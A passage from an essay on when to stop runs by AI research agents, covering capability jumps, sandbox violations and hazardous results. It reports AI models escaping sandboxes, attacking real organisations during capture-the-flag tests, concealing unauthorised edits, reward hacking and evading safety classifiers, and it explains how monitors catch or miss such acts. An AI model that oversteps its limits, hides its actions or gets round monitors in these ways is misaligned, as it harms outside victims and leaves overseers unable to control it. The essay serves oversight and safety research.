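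Under the July revision, Anthropic would also not consider the threshold crossed if AI did most of the research but other sources of progress were declining, so that the overall pace stayed level. This applies even if progress were dramatically faster than it would be without AI. Anthropic reasons that the level trend might well continue. That is defensible for a threshold meant to detect runaway acceleration, but the company could become heavily dependent on AI researchers without activating the rule. The 26% of research work that Claude led in August does not count towards the threshold by itself.

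OpenAI uses a leading and a lagging indicator at the Critical level. The leading indicator is an agent that does research better than any human scientist. The lagging indicator is a generational improvement in models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. If OpenAI waited four months to confirm the lagging indicator, the models would meanwhile have made as much progress as in 20 months at the 2024 pace.

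Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, proposed in 2025 that developers pause on early signs that AI is accelerating AI progress, while there is still time to respond. The case for acting early is stronger here than in biology or cyber, because each month of delay does more harm than the one before. However, early signs are ambiguous, since a burst of progress might come from a larger budget, a new data centre or one good idea. Anthropic's definition partly allows for early action because it counts a doubling that the company "observe[s] or expect[s]", so a credible forecast could be enough. An organisation following Forethought's proposal could pause briefly and hold a formal review after a smaller acceleration, such as 1.3 times the usual pace over two model generations.

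### How far below the threshold to stop

A trigger set exactly at the threshold will usually take effect too late, because models improve between tests. The right margin below the threshold depends on how fast the capability grows and how often it is tested.

Suppose the ability doubles every five months and the organisation tests it every two months. Between tests it can grow by a factor of 2^(2/5), or about 1.32. The trigger therefore has to be at or below 1 ÷ 1.32 of the threshold, which is about 76%. More generally:

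trigger ≤ threshold ÷ 2^(t/d)

Here t is the time between tests and d is the time the ability takes to double.

If the threshold is the ability to complete research tasks that take an expert 40 hours, the trigger should be at about 30 hours. If the organisation sets the trigger at 35 hours, a model measured at 34 hours in March does not set it off, and by May the model can complete tasks of nearly 45 hours.

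At 76%, a model that just misses the trigger in one test can arrive at the threshold on the day of the next. That leaves no time to analyse the result and act, so t should include the response as well as the interval between tests. If the response takes a month, the model has three months to grow, and the trigger falls to about 66% of the threshold. With six months between tests and an immediate response, it would be about 44%. In October 2024 Anthropic extended its maximum interval between full evaluations from three months to six, because the shorter one had led to rushed testing. The reason was a good one, but at this assumed growth rate the longer interval would have required a much lower trigger. (Anthropic's rule also required new tests after a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power and algorithmic efficiency, so the calendar was not its only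 protection.)

The calculation needs a scale on which ability can double, such as the length of task a model can complete. A percentage score doesn't work, because a model at 61% cannot double its score. The calculation also needs a doubling time, and the cautious choice is the shortest one that recent data make plausible. If the ability might double in three months instead of five, a two-month interval puts the trigger at 63% of the threshold instead of 76%. Weak testing also lowers the trigger. If a test probably draws out only four-fifths of a model's true ability, the 76% trigger becomes a measured score of about 61% of the threshold.

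Anthropic's first policy called for a margin of this kind, a sixfold buffer in effective compute between the models it tested and the threshold. The company later acknowledged that its evaluations in one area had not been designed to establish that buffer. In 2024 it dropped the figure, saying that the science of evaluation could not yet support confident predictions about the right size. Such a buffer has to be converted into a test score, and nobody knew how to do that reliably. Measuring the growth of the ability itself avoids the conversion but still assumes that past growth will continue, so a low trigger should come with frequent tests.

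### When a score jumps during a run

The margin protects against steady improvement between scheduled tests, but offers little protection when an agent finds a better training method and its model gains a year's worth of ability overnight. OpenAI's framework covers minor updates with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability", but someone must first have predicted an update's effect to recognize that an increase is unexpected.

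The research team should therefore record an expected range before each experiment. In the chemistry group's overnight run, the model started at 61 on a held-out test. Suppose that 20 earlier changes of the same kind had never moved the score by more than four points. The team records a range of 57 to 65 and the reason for it, and stores the note where the agent cannot edit it. It also sets an outer limit of 73, which is 12 points above the starting score, or three times the largest earlier movement. The test repeats automatically if the score falls between 65 and 73, and the run pauses if it goes above 73. The score of 88 at 23:40 is far above that limit, so it would pause the run.

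The range of expected scores needs a lower limit as well as an upper one, because a sudden fall may mean that the test is broken or that the model has begun to underperform on purpose. Near the top of a scale, the team should count errors instead of points, because an improvement from 94 to 97 out of 100 looks small but halves the number of errors.

When a result is outside the range, four explanations deserve a check.

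| Explanation | What to do | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked answers | Use new questions that the model cannot have seen | The score is high on old questions and ordinary on new ones |
| Faulty grader | Submit answers already known to be right, wrong or blank | The grader accepts bad answers |
| Reward hacking | Read the agent's actions and grade a sample by hand | The agent satisfies the grader without doing the task |
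| Real gain | Repeat the experiment with and without the change | The gain appears on new questions and disappears without the change |

Checking the grader first makes sense because it takes minutes and a faulty grader makes the other checks meaningless. Even careful organisations misconfigure evaluations. OpenAI did so with HealthBench, a medical test, and corrected Astra's scores 19 days after publishing them.

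A high score on a capability test can reflect both leaked answers and real ability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen the material before, so it built a new version from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra still did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol and used much less text. Twenty items are too few for a precise score, but they were enough to show that leaked answers could not account for the whole advantage, so dismissing the original result as contamination would have missed a real ability.

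Evidence of reward hacking should not reassure anyone, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. If investigators find that the agent cheated, they should also establish what it had to do to cheat and whether it left its permitted area to do so.

These checks can take hours or days, so the rule must specify what happens in the meantime. The run should pause immediately if the score measures a dangerous ability, if the agent has tools that would let it use a new ability outside the experiment, or if training is still strengthening whatever caused the jump. If the jump is in a harmless measure and the run is well isolated and no longer training, the decision to pause can wait until morning. Even then, nobody should copy the new model into other projects before someone has explained the result.

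The team also needs a deadline for explaining the jump. If nobody has found the cause after, say, two working days, the organisation should treat the jump as a real gain and compare it with its capability thresholds. Otherwise people gradually come to accept the result without an explanation, especially when it is good news for the project.

A pause at 23:40 might have lost the chemistry group a night's work for a problem no more serious than leaked test answers, but it would have come before both the blocked download and the toxic ranking.

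## Attempts to leave the sandbox as grounds for stopping

The chemistry group's agent also tried to download a file from a site that was not on its list of permitted sites. Unlike a dangerous capability, a boundary violation like this can be detected without a special test, because the filter that blocks it also records it. But agents commit many violations, and most do no harm. An organisation would finish little research if it halted a run for every violation, but ignoring the small ones would mean missing the kind of warning that preceded the Hugging Face intrusion.

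### Four levels of violation

The scale below ranks violations by how far the agent got, because reviewers can usually determine that from a log within minutes, while working out what the agent intended can take weeks.

| Level | What the agent did | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Failed probing | Tried to cross a boundary, which held | Log a single blocked attempt. Pause the run if the agent tries another way |
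| 2. Unapproved tool or channel | Used something within its environment that its task did not permit, such as a shared server for messages | Pause, then escalate |
| 3. Access to another system | Entered a machine, account or network outside its sandbox | Halt the run and escalate. Halt all similar runs if they have the same route open to them |
| 4. Effects on outsiders | Took, changed or published something beyond the organisation's control | Halt all similar runs and consider pausing the programme |

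If the agent hides a violation, the response should move up one level. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's testing, describes an early version that found a way to edit files it had no permission to edit, then kept the changes out of the files' history. This would be level 2 if judged only by how far the agent got, but the run should end because concealment destroys the records the scale depends on.

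### Whether a failed attempt counts as much as a success

OpenAI gave an unreleased model the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The company told the model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the model instead followed the contest's instructions to submit through GitHub, a public code-sharing site. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the sandbox blocked outside access, but within an hour the model had found a weakness and posted its entry.

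OpenAI quickly closed the submission, though it does not say who noticed the submission. By then other contestants had seen the method, and six later record-setting entries cited it. After this and similar incidents, OpenAI paused internal deployment of the model. It restored limited access after retraining the model and adding a monitor that follows whole sessions and can pause them.

This case is at level 4 because the model published its result, even though the result was harmless and other contestants found it useful. The hour before publication is relevant to failed attempts, because a rule that counted only successes would have allowed the model to keep searching until it had published something OpenAI could not take back. Earlier models gave up on that part of the task when they hit the same barrier, so a blocked attempt was usually their last, but a persistent model may make many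 more.

There is also a more general argument for treating failed and successful escape attempts alike, which is that both provide much the same evidence about the agent, since success depends largely on the sandbox.

However, many blocked attempts are innocent. Ordinary software checks for updates automatically, and an agent may copy an instruction that contains a forbidden address. Unlike a blocked attempt, a successful one proves that the sandbox has a hole, which other agents may be using, and there may be a victim to notify.

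The best compromise is to respond to a deliberate but failed escape attempt as quickly as to a successful one, but more mildly. Pausing the run is enough while the boundary holds, whereas a successful escape may require halting other runs too. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a stricter response for its test environments. When a model aggressively probes the environment or tries to escape, a classifier (a program that sorts actions into allowed and suspicious) blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The stricter response makes sense for evaluations, which are usually easy to repeat.

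"Aggressively" needs a definition that an engineer on call at night can apply. One reasonable definition is that the agent tries a second route after the first one fails, or uses a credential nobody gave it. Engineers should also count attempts across all runs, because if fifty agents each try once to get into the same server, the attempts are probably not unrelated accidents.

Under this rule, the chemistry agent's single blocked download would normally go into the log and the run would continue. But it came after an unexplained jump in the score, and an unexplained event shortly before a violation is another reason to move up a level. If the run had not already stopped at 23:40, it should have paused at 01:15.

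OpenAI's own ratings show that there is still much room to disagree about severity. When OpenAI replayed earlier misconduct with the new safeguards in place, the monitor missed some cases that the company rated low severity. In one, the model had, without good reason, entered other machines belonging to its user and tried to enter those of other employees. That is level 3 on the scale used here. Halting seems right even if the model did no damage, because it was seeking access its task did not need.

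### When the test asks for an escape

In a test of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a simulated user told the model to escape its sandbox and find a way to message the researcher in charge. The model gained broad internet access from a computer that was supposed to reach only a few chosen services, and it emailed the researcher. It then posted details of its method on several obscure but public websites, which nobody had asked it to do. The test did not show that the model could reach Anthropic's internal systems or its own weights, the files it would need to run independently.

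In its description of the episode, Anthropic mentions no alarm apart from that email. It does not say how long the model continued or whether anyone ended the run.

A rule against leaving the sandbox is useless here because leaving was the task. The violation was everything the model did after completing it. A test of this kind should end when the agent succeeds, since there was nothing further to learn from letting the agent continue once the researcher had the message.

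Anthropic's August rules for outside testers come close to this. Before an evaluation, testers should ask the model to try to break out of the sandbox, and instruct it to stop and report if it succeeds. They should supervise the attempt closely and run it without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox. The Mythos Preview test would have broken at least two of these rules, because the model could reach the internet and the researcher was in a park rather than supervising closely.

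### When the test asks for an attack

The three Claude incidents that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026 took place in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions allowed any method and set no limits on where to look. They also wrongly stated that the model had no internet access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) identifies six runs in which Claude broke into the systems of three real organisations.

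| Model | What it did | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a real company that shared its fictional target's name. In the most aggressive run it downloaded user records and deleted an account | In that run, the company's system stopped responding |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 outside systems, then used credentials from one to enter a security company's database | The session timed out |
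| An internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 addresses after its own target shut down, then broke into a company's systems | The model recognised a real company and stopped |

The runs lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, and the earliest dated from April. Anthropic noticed none of them at the time. The public package library removed Mythos 5's package after about an hour, but the two victims Anthropic had reached by 30 July had detected nothing.

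Anthropic began searching its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own incident. That day it found transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet, and it stopped all its cyber evaluations before confirming any break-ins. It identified the three incidents the next day. Anthropic was right to stop before confirming, because the evaluations could wait and another run might have been attacking someone.

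The search covered 141,006 runs but missed a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic found in August. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its task impossible and tried to abandon it, but the command for doing so did not work. The model then broke into an outsider's system.

The action counts in Anthropic's later assessment show that a halt at first contact with the internet would have prevented most of the harm. Mythos 5 reached the real internet at about its 30th action and published the package at around its 1,400th. But in the Opus 4.7 run, the model found the real company's site at action 1,816 and began downloading users' email addresses at action 1,841. No person on call could be expected to step in within 25 actions, so the halt has to be automatic.

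A stopping rule also should not depend on whether the agent thinks its target is real. In July, Anthropic attributed the incidents mainly to Claude's belief that it was in a simulation. It has since withdrawn its strong claims about what Claude believed, and now attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from the run piece by piece, they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the run itself, the model had clearly recognised signs of the real internet in only about 1% of its actions.

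The research model's decision to stop, which looked encouraging in July, may have been luck. When Anthropic replayed the run from the moment the model recognised the company, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. Replays of Mythos 5 suggest that momentum is part of the problem. A reminder of which systems it was allowed to touch stopped that model in 90% of replays when it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. An early halt therefore also helps by stopping the agent before it has built up a long record of misconduct to continue.

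People disagree about how much to blame the agent when the test itself calls for hacking. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," says Mitchell, a sceptic quoted in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. Mitchell worries more about the people who give capable agents the tools and access to do harm. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI-scheming research group Apollo Research, replies that agents repeatedly chose routes their operators had not authorised.

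Mitchell's point is a good reason not to count attacks on the assigned target as violations, and Hobbhahn's is a good reason to count attacks on anything else. But a monitor can tell these attacks apart only if someone has written down which targets the agent may attack, and nobody had done so in the Claude exercises.

Anthropic now asks testers to list the permitted targets and actions in every prompt and to give the same list to the monitor, which should end the exercise if the agent goes beyond it. Testers should phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment, which may turn out to be false. The list matters most when testers deliberately give the agent internet access, as the UK AI Security Institute did in its test of Mythos 5, because no sandbox boundary then marks the limit. Anthropic also paused some of its riskier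 training for several weeks after the incidents.

### The cost of halting for every violation

Lesser violations are common. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, which METR compiled for its Frontier Risk Report, lists 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intentions. The report assessed the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026. METR scores each case for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its permitted scope) and deception (what it did to avoid detection). Twenty-five cases involve both. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. None of the agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR thinks routine monitoring could have caught every case.

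The count of 44 incidents is a poor guide to how often such incidents happen. METR judged more than 100 solutions in its own tests to be cheating, but included only the 18 incidents from those tests that it thought most interesting. It also included all 24 incidents that it found described in enough detail in public documents. Of these, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI post, which probably reflects how much each company publishes rather than whose agents behave worst. Companies supplied the last two incidents anonymously.

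According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents faced with hard tasks "routinely" overreached or deceived people to finish the work or appear to finish it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent took egregious action to gain long-term power.

Even a very low rate of violations becomes a problem in long runs. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, or launched subagents with those checks disabled, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (single responses from the model). Suppose the true rate were exactly 0.01% and the violations fell at random. The chance that a run of 2,000 responses contained at least one would be

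1 − (1 − 0.0001)^2000 ≈ 18%

A rule that halted on any violation would then end nearly one long run in five. Reviewing the halted runs would also take too much staff time. Anthropic's internal monitor blocked more than 20,000 actions in August. Not all of them were boundary violations, but if each one halted a run and needed a half-hour review, that would take 10,000 hours, or the full-time work of about 60 people.

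Some of these halts would lose less work than they appear to, because agents often try to cross a boundary when they cannot finish the task any other way. Anthropic built simulated tasks that a model could not complete without probing or breaking its sandbox. Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to cross the boundary in 70% of runs, Mythos 5 in 59%, Claude Opus 5 in 15%, and Mythos 5.1 in none. Halting those runs would have lost no legitimate result, because the tasks had no permitted solution. Before restarting a run halted for this reason, the team should check that the task has a permitted solution, or the next agent will meet the same obstacle.

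### Logging every violation and investigating the worst

To handle the volume of incidents, METR proposed on 28 July 2026 to record all of them and investigate only the most serious in depth. It recommended that independent researchers lead the investigations or at least review them thoroughly. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* gives the details.

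Investigators would first establish what happened, including which safeguards were active, how the agent's reasoning changed, whether copies of the model colluded, and whether the agent would have gone further in other circumstances. They would then look for the cause, including whether particular training runs had strengthened the behaviour, and check whether the developer's planned remedy would address that cause or only the latest symptom. They would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts and interview staff. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, so it suggests using a narrower inquiry to publish basic facts sooner.

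Anthropic's experience supports this two-stage approach. Its first report came a week after the search began and gave the affected organisations and the public the essential facts, but its explanation of Claude's behaviour did not hold up under closer study. Anthropic has since signed an agreement that gives METR an initial eight weeks, with access to employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. OpenAI's outside investigators had six days on site and were limited to a fixed range of dates.

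On the scale above, every level 4 violation deserves an investigation, as does any level 3 violation that the agent tried to hide. A small random sample from the lower levels is also worth investigating, to check that staff are rating violations correctly.

The log can miss incidents because it contains only what somebody detects. METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report. In October, METR warned that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and argued that companies should protect their recording tools as carefully as their most critical security systems. At a minimum, the agent must not be able to edit the log.

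Even so, a shared log would have helped OpenAI before July. If it had contained a single entry from May, filed under the package server's name, the responders on 27 June would have known that agents had been using the server as a message board for at least a month.

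## Hazardous research results as grounds for stopping

The chemistry group's agent saved a toxic ranking at 03:50 that neither a capability threshold nor a boundary rule would have caught. The ranking would be just as dangerous if a careful chemist had written it, so the group needs a rule about results as well as rules about the agent.

### Why a result needs its own rule

Halting the run helps less after a hazardous result than after a boundary violation. Disconnecting an agent stops it from going further into someone's network, but a finding remains after the run ends. By 03:51 the ranking is in the output folder, the agent's transcript and the monitor's records, and the nightly backup will soon copy all three. A subagent may already be using it as the starting point for another task. If the group later trains a model on its old transcripts, the model could learn the ranking.

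The hazard may also be unrecognisable until the result exists. This agent ordinarily lists compound names beside scores, so somebody has to read the column heading to see the problem. Recognition can take much longer in mathematics, where a theorem about an abstract structure may turn out weeks later to weaken a code that banks use. Screening the agent's instructions would not help in either case, because they were harmless.

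The trigger should therefore be a written description of dangerous outputs. For the chemistry group it could be "any output that ranks, designs or improves a substance by its ability to injure people". A mathematics group could use "any method that makes it easier to attack a system people rely on". Both descriptions will also cover some harmless work (a table of known poisons for a safety manual fits the first), so the agent should first pause.

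The pause has to come quickly, because research agents normally pursue interesting results. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview developed and verified an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, in about 60 hours of work with several agents, according to The Hacker News (2026). At that speed, an agent that finds a promising hint on Friday evening could have a finished method by Monday.

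### The order of decisions

An organisation that suspects a hazardous finding has five decisions to make, in this order:

1. Stop generating further detail. Pause the run and its subagents, and cancel any job that uses the result. Nobody should ask the agent to explain, check or summarise what it found, because each answer may be a more usable version of the hazard.
2. Restrict the record. Move one copy to storage that only two or three named people can open, and lock the rest, including transcripts, alerts and backups.
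3. Get a qualified judgement. A specialist with no stake in the project should decide whether the result is real, whether it is new, and how much more work would turn it into a means of harm.
4. Notify the people who can reduce the harm, such as the maintainers of a vulnerable system, quite apart from any legal duty to report an incident. They need to know what to protect, which is often much less than the whole finding.
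5. Decide whether to continue the research, publish part of it or withhold it.

The organisation should restrict access to the result first, because a specialist may need days to judge it and copying a file takes a second. It should wait for that judgement before notifying others, because an unnecessary warning spreads the finding to more people and makes them less likely to heed the next one. If somebody is already using the result to do harm, the organisation should notify those at risk immediately, even if the specialist hasn't finished.

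Deleting everything at the second step would leave the specialist with nothing to judge and investigators unable to find out who had opened the file.

The engineer on call can take the first two steps at 03:50 without knowing any toxicology, which is a good practical reason to put them first. A toxicologist can read the ranking in the morning. If the top entries are familiar industrial poisons, the group can clear the ranking from the agent's working material and resume. If several are unfamiliar and plausible, nobody should make one to test it. Since no vendor could issue a repair, the group would probably tell its institution's safety officer, destroy the list and keep only a note that it had existed.

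### Cryptographic results that Anthropic published

Cryptography is the best recent test of these decisions, because AI models found several results within a few months and the companies handled them differently. Most encryption on the internet depends on mathematical problems that are easy to set and very hard to solve. A large quantum computer could solve some of them, so NIST, the US standards agency, has approved "post-quantum" replacements. Several of these rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

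The HAWK attack was the easiest to handle because HAWK was only a candidate for a post-quantum standard, and no production system used it. For the smallest version, the attack cut the expected work of recovering a secret key from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remained impractical to break. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) published the result on 28 July. The company had told HAWK's designers in June, according to the newsletter qtonicquantum, and they withdrew the scheme 17 hours after publication. They were able to act quickly because they had had weeks to check the mathematics.

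The lattice papers that Anthropic published on 30 November looked more alarming. An unreleased Claude model had found a new quantum attack on some of the structured lattice problems related to NIST's new standards. On 16 November, Anthropic gave the results to several outside cryptographers, who published their own judgement on the same day as the papers. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concludes that, against the actual standards, the new attack needs vastly more computation than known attacks. It would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations even against the smallest versions. The result matters because it changes how security grows as one kind of lattice gets larger.

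CIRG expects someone to improve the attack soon but does not know whether the improvements will reach practical systems. It still welcomed publication and advised everyone to continue moving to the new standards. NIST (2026) said on 3 December that it had assessed the results and remained confident in those standards. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) also found no threat to post-quantum cryptography.

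In this case the outside judgement made publication much safer. Without it, readers would have had to decide for themselves whether a new attack on next-generation encryption was an emergency, and many would have guessed wrong.

### Cryptographic results that Anthropic and OpenAI withheld

On 2 December the US National Security Agency and two other agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography already in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". In a joint statement three days later (Anthropic, 2026), the companies confirmed their involvement. Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI had separately found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models, and had promptly told the US government.

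| | HAWK attack | Lattice papers | Weaknesses announced in December |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it affects | A candidate that no production system used | Mathematics related to new standards, with no practical attack on them | Some cryptography now protecting the internet |
| Who heard first | HAWK's designers | Several outside cryptographers | The US government |
| What the public received | The method | The method | No algorithm names, methods or discovery dates |
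| Who could check it | Anyone | Anyone | People with access to restricted information |

The companies restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and began adding safeguards to stop those models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. The safeguards are easy to forget, but they matter because a model that has found a weakness once can probably find it again for somebody else, even if the original findings are secure.

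Britain's NCSC gave a limited second opinion. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) quotes its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, as saying that the discovery was new and valid and "not in the same ballpark" as the lattice papers. But the NCSC had learned of it from its US partner through classified channels, and Whitehouse referred questions about who found it to the NSA. His statement is decent evidence that the weaknesses exist, but outsiders can learn little from it about how bad they are.

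The most contentious decision has been whether to continue the research. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story based on two unnamed sources, reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. Anthropic's work had reportedly been on hold since October, but it shared its lattice papers in mid-November, so either that work was already complete or the pause did not cover it. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, also describes a request to pause but could not establish whether every company complied. The NSA has disputed these reports, according to Barrett's *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that the government was right to decide how such work proceeds.

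If the reports are accurate, the pause was a reasonable first step but incomplete, since neither the NSA nor the companies have published a condition for resuming. Reuters' sources said Anthropic lost nearly two months of work, and cited estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. The NSA is also considering security clearances for researchers and a "first look" at significant findings. One source said such rules might cause some foreign cryptographers to lose access to their own work.

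How long secrecy can protect anyone depends on how soon somebody else finds the same thing. The joint statement does not reveal whether Anthropic and OpenAI found the same weaknesses, but two companies finding weaknesses separately suggests that others will follow. Suppose the average wait for an independent discovery is 12 months and the chance is the same every month. The probability that somebody has found the weakness after t months is

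1 − e^(−t/12)

Both companies plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the middle of 2027, about seven months after the announcement. By then the probability would be about 44%. A hospital or small utility that needs three years would face a probability of about 95%. Nobody knows the true rate, but slower organisations would face a higher probability at any plausible rate. Secrecy therefore mostly helps organisations that can move fast, while an early warning is worth more than secrecy to the rest.

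### Precedents in biology and chemistry

*Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment that a small drug company ran after accepting an invitation to speak at a conference on chemical and biological threats. Its researchers changed a model that normally avoids toxic molecules so that it generated them instead. In less than six hours, it produced about 40,000 molecules that met the researchers' chosen score threshold, including known chemical weapons and new molecules that it predicted would be even more toxic. The researchers made none of the molecules, so the predictions for the new ones remain untested.

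The researchers admitted that they had never considered misuse of their models before the invitation. They had set no stopping point in advance and had to choose one after they saw the output. They published an account of the exercise without the list of molecules, and observed that they could delete the molecules but not the knowledge of how to recreate them. Withholding the list does little once the idea behind it is public.

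In *Confronting Risks of Mirror Life*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) argued that nobody should try to create a mirror bacterium unless compelling evidence shows that it would be safe, and that funders should not pay for such work. The molecules of living things have a "handedness", and a mirror bacterium would have all of them reversed, which might let it evade the defences of people, animals and plants. The 38 signatories included scientists who had been working towards creating mirror life. They thought success was at least a decade away, so they could set a stopping point before anyone was close to creating a mirror bacterium and while few careers depended on the work.

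In Microsoft's study of DNA-synthesis screening, the researchers identified the point at which to stop while the work was under way. Companies that make DNA to order use software to check for dangerous sequences. In *Strengthening Nucleic Acid Biosecurity Screening Against Generative Protein Design Tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) used AI to redesign 72 proteins of concern into more than 70,000 variants on a computer. The screening software missed many of them. The researchers told the software's makers and waited for repairs before publishing in October 2025, about two years after the project began. The repaired tools caught about 97% of the variants most likely to still work. The paper is public, but a biosecurity organisation gives the sensitive data only to researchers whose purpose it has checked.

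This is probably the best model for a research agent's findings because it keeps most of the scientific value while leaving out what an attacker would want. It works only if there is someone to notify who can fix the problem. The mirror-life scientists had no such person, so their only safe option was not to start the work.

US policy also tries to stop dangerous gain-of-function research early. Such research makes a pathogen or toxin more harmful or easier to spread. An executive order of May 2025 suspended federal funding for it until the government had written a policy to replace the 2024 rules. Those rules covered dual-use research, meaning legitimate work that others could misuse, and required researchers to keep assessing it while it was under way. Funders can only consider results they anticipate, so funding decisions are a weak control on agents whose results surprise their operators.

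A 2016 grant condition shows how a stopping rule can cover unexpected results. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) allowed the nonprofit EcoHealth Alliance to continue some experiments with bat coronaviruses, but required it to stop them and report to the NIH if a modified virus grew more than ten times as much as the original strain. The condition set a measurable trigger, an action and an authority in advance, but it still led to a dispute. In 2021 the NIH told Congress that EcoHealth had failed to report such a result promptly, while EcoHealth maintained that it had included the data in its 2018 report. The rule relied on EcoHealth to monitor its own experiments, even though it had an incentive to continue them. A laboratory would repeat this mistake if it let its research agent decide whether the agent's own findings are hazardous.

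### Whether scientific agents recognise a hazard

An agent that could reliably recognise hazardous results would notice them sooner than any other observer could, whatever its general instructions on refusal. Published tests give some reason to doubt that agents can do this, though most of them measure an easier task.

*Emergent Autonomous Scientific Research Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Boiko, MacKnight and Gomes, 2023) describes an early trial in which the researchers asked a chemistry agent to make 11 illegal drugs and chemical weapons. The agent went ahead with a plan for four and refused the other seven, five of them only after searching for information about the substance. So even when the request itself was dangerous, the agent often had to do some research before it noticed the danger.

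*SafeScientist* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger test, with 240 risky research tasks in six scientific fields and another 120 tasks with 30 simulated laboratory tools. It also describes a research agent with four layers of protection, which check the request, the conversation between agents, the use of tools and the finished paper. The agent scored 35% better on safety than earlier AI-scientist systems, with no loss in research quality. The check on the finished paper is the most relevant layer here, because it can catch a hazard that was absent from the request. But by the time an agent writes a paper, it has usually spread the result through its code, notes and data files.

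*LabSafety Bench*, which Zhou, Yang and colleagues first released in 2024 and later expanded, covers physical safety in the laboratory. It has 765 multiple-choice questions and 404 realistic scenarios, from which the researchers derived 3,128 open-ended tasks. None of the 19 models in the expanded study exceeded 70% accuracy at identifying hazards. Hazards such as spills and incompatible chemicals are a different problem from dangerous discoveries, but a model that misses them gives little reason for confidence that it would recognize a dangerous discovery.

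All these tests used models that are now well behind the best, so their scores are a poor guide to how current agents would perform. A more lasting problem with their design is that the tasks generally contain the hazard from the start, whereas the chemistry group's agent had a harmless assignment and reached a dangerous result several hours later. A model could refuse all 11 dangerous requests in the 2023 trial and still save the toxic ranking without comment. Until someone tests that situation directly, an organisation should have a separate program read the agent's outputs and use the agent's own warnings as an extra alarm.

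### The costs of secrecy

Withholding a result delays the people who need to defend against it. VandeHei reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had been discussing their cryptographic progress with the government since the summer, and the public warning came in December. The companies will not give the discovery dates, so outsiders cannot work out how much of that time defenders lost.

Partial secrecy also caused much confusion. On the same day that the NSA joined the other agencies in the calmer statement, it spoke of a "significant threat" in a release quoted by Tsai (2026) in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) complains that NIST named no algorithms and seemed to address only the lattice papers, while the experts who knew more had promised to stay silent. Soghoian fears that frightened organisations will rush their upgrades and take down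 important systems.

The NSA's guidance also gave clues to the secret, because it told operators of sensitive networks which encryption methods to remove (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). On the day it appeared, the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda compared it with the agency's earlier advice and published a guess at which family of algorithms was affected (Valsorda, 2026, *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*). An attacker could have done the same. Defenders need to know what to replace, so the name of a vulnerable system is usually the part of a finding that is hardest to keep secret and least useful to withhold.

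Secrecy also makes claims harder to check. Outside cryptographers could estimate the resources needed for the lattice attack and explain why it was not an emergency. For the December weaknesses, the public has to trust two companies that sell the models involved and an intelligence agency that benefits when foreign encryption is weak. CIRG has asked AI companies to share what they tried, which systems resisted attack and how much effort they spent on each. Information about the failed attacks would help engineers choose replacements, and much of it would be of very little use to an attacker.

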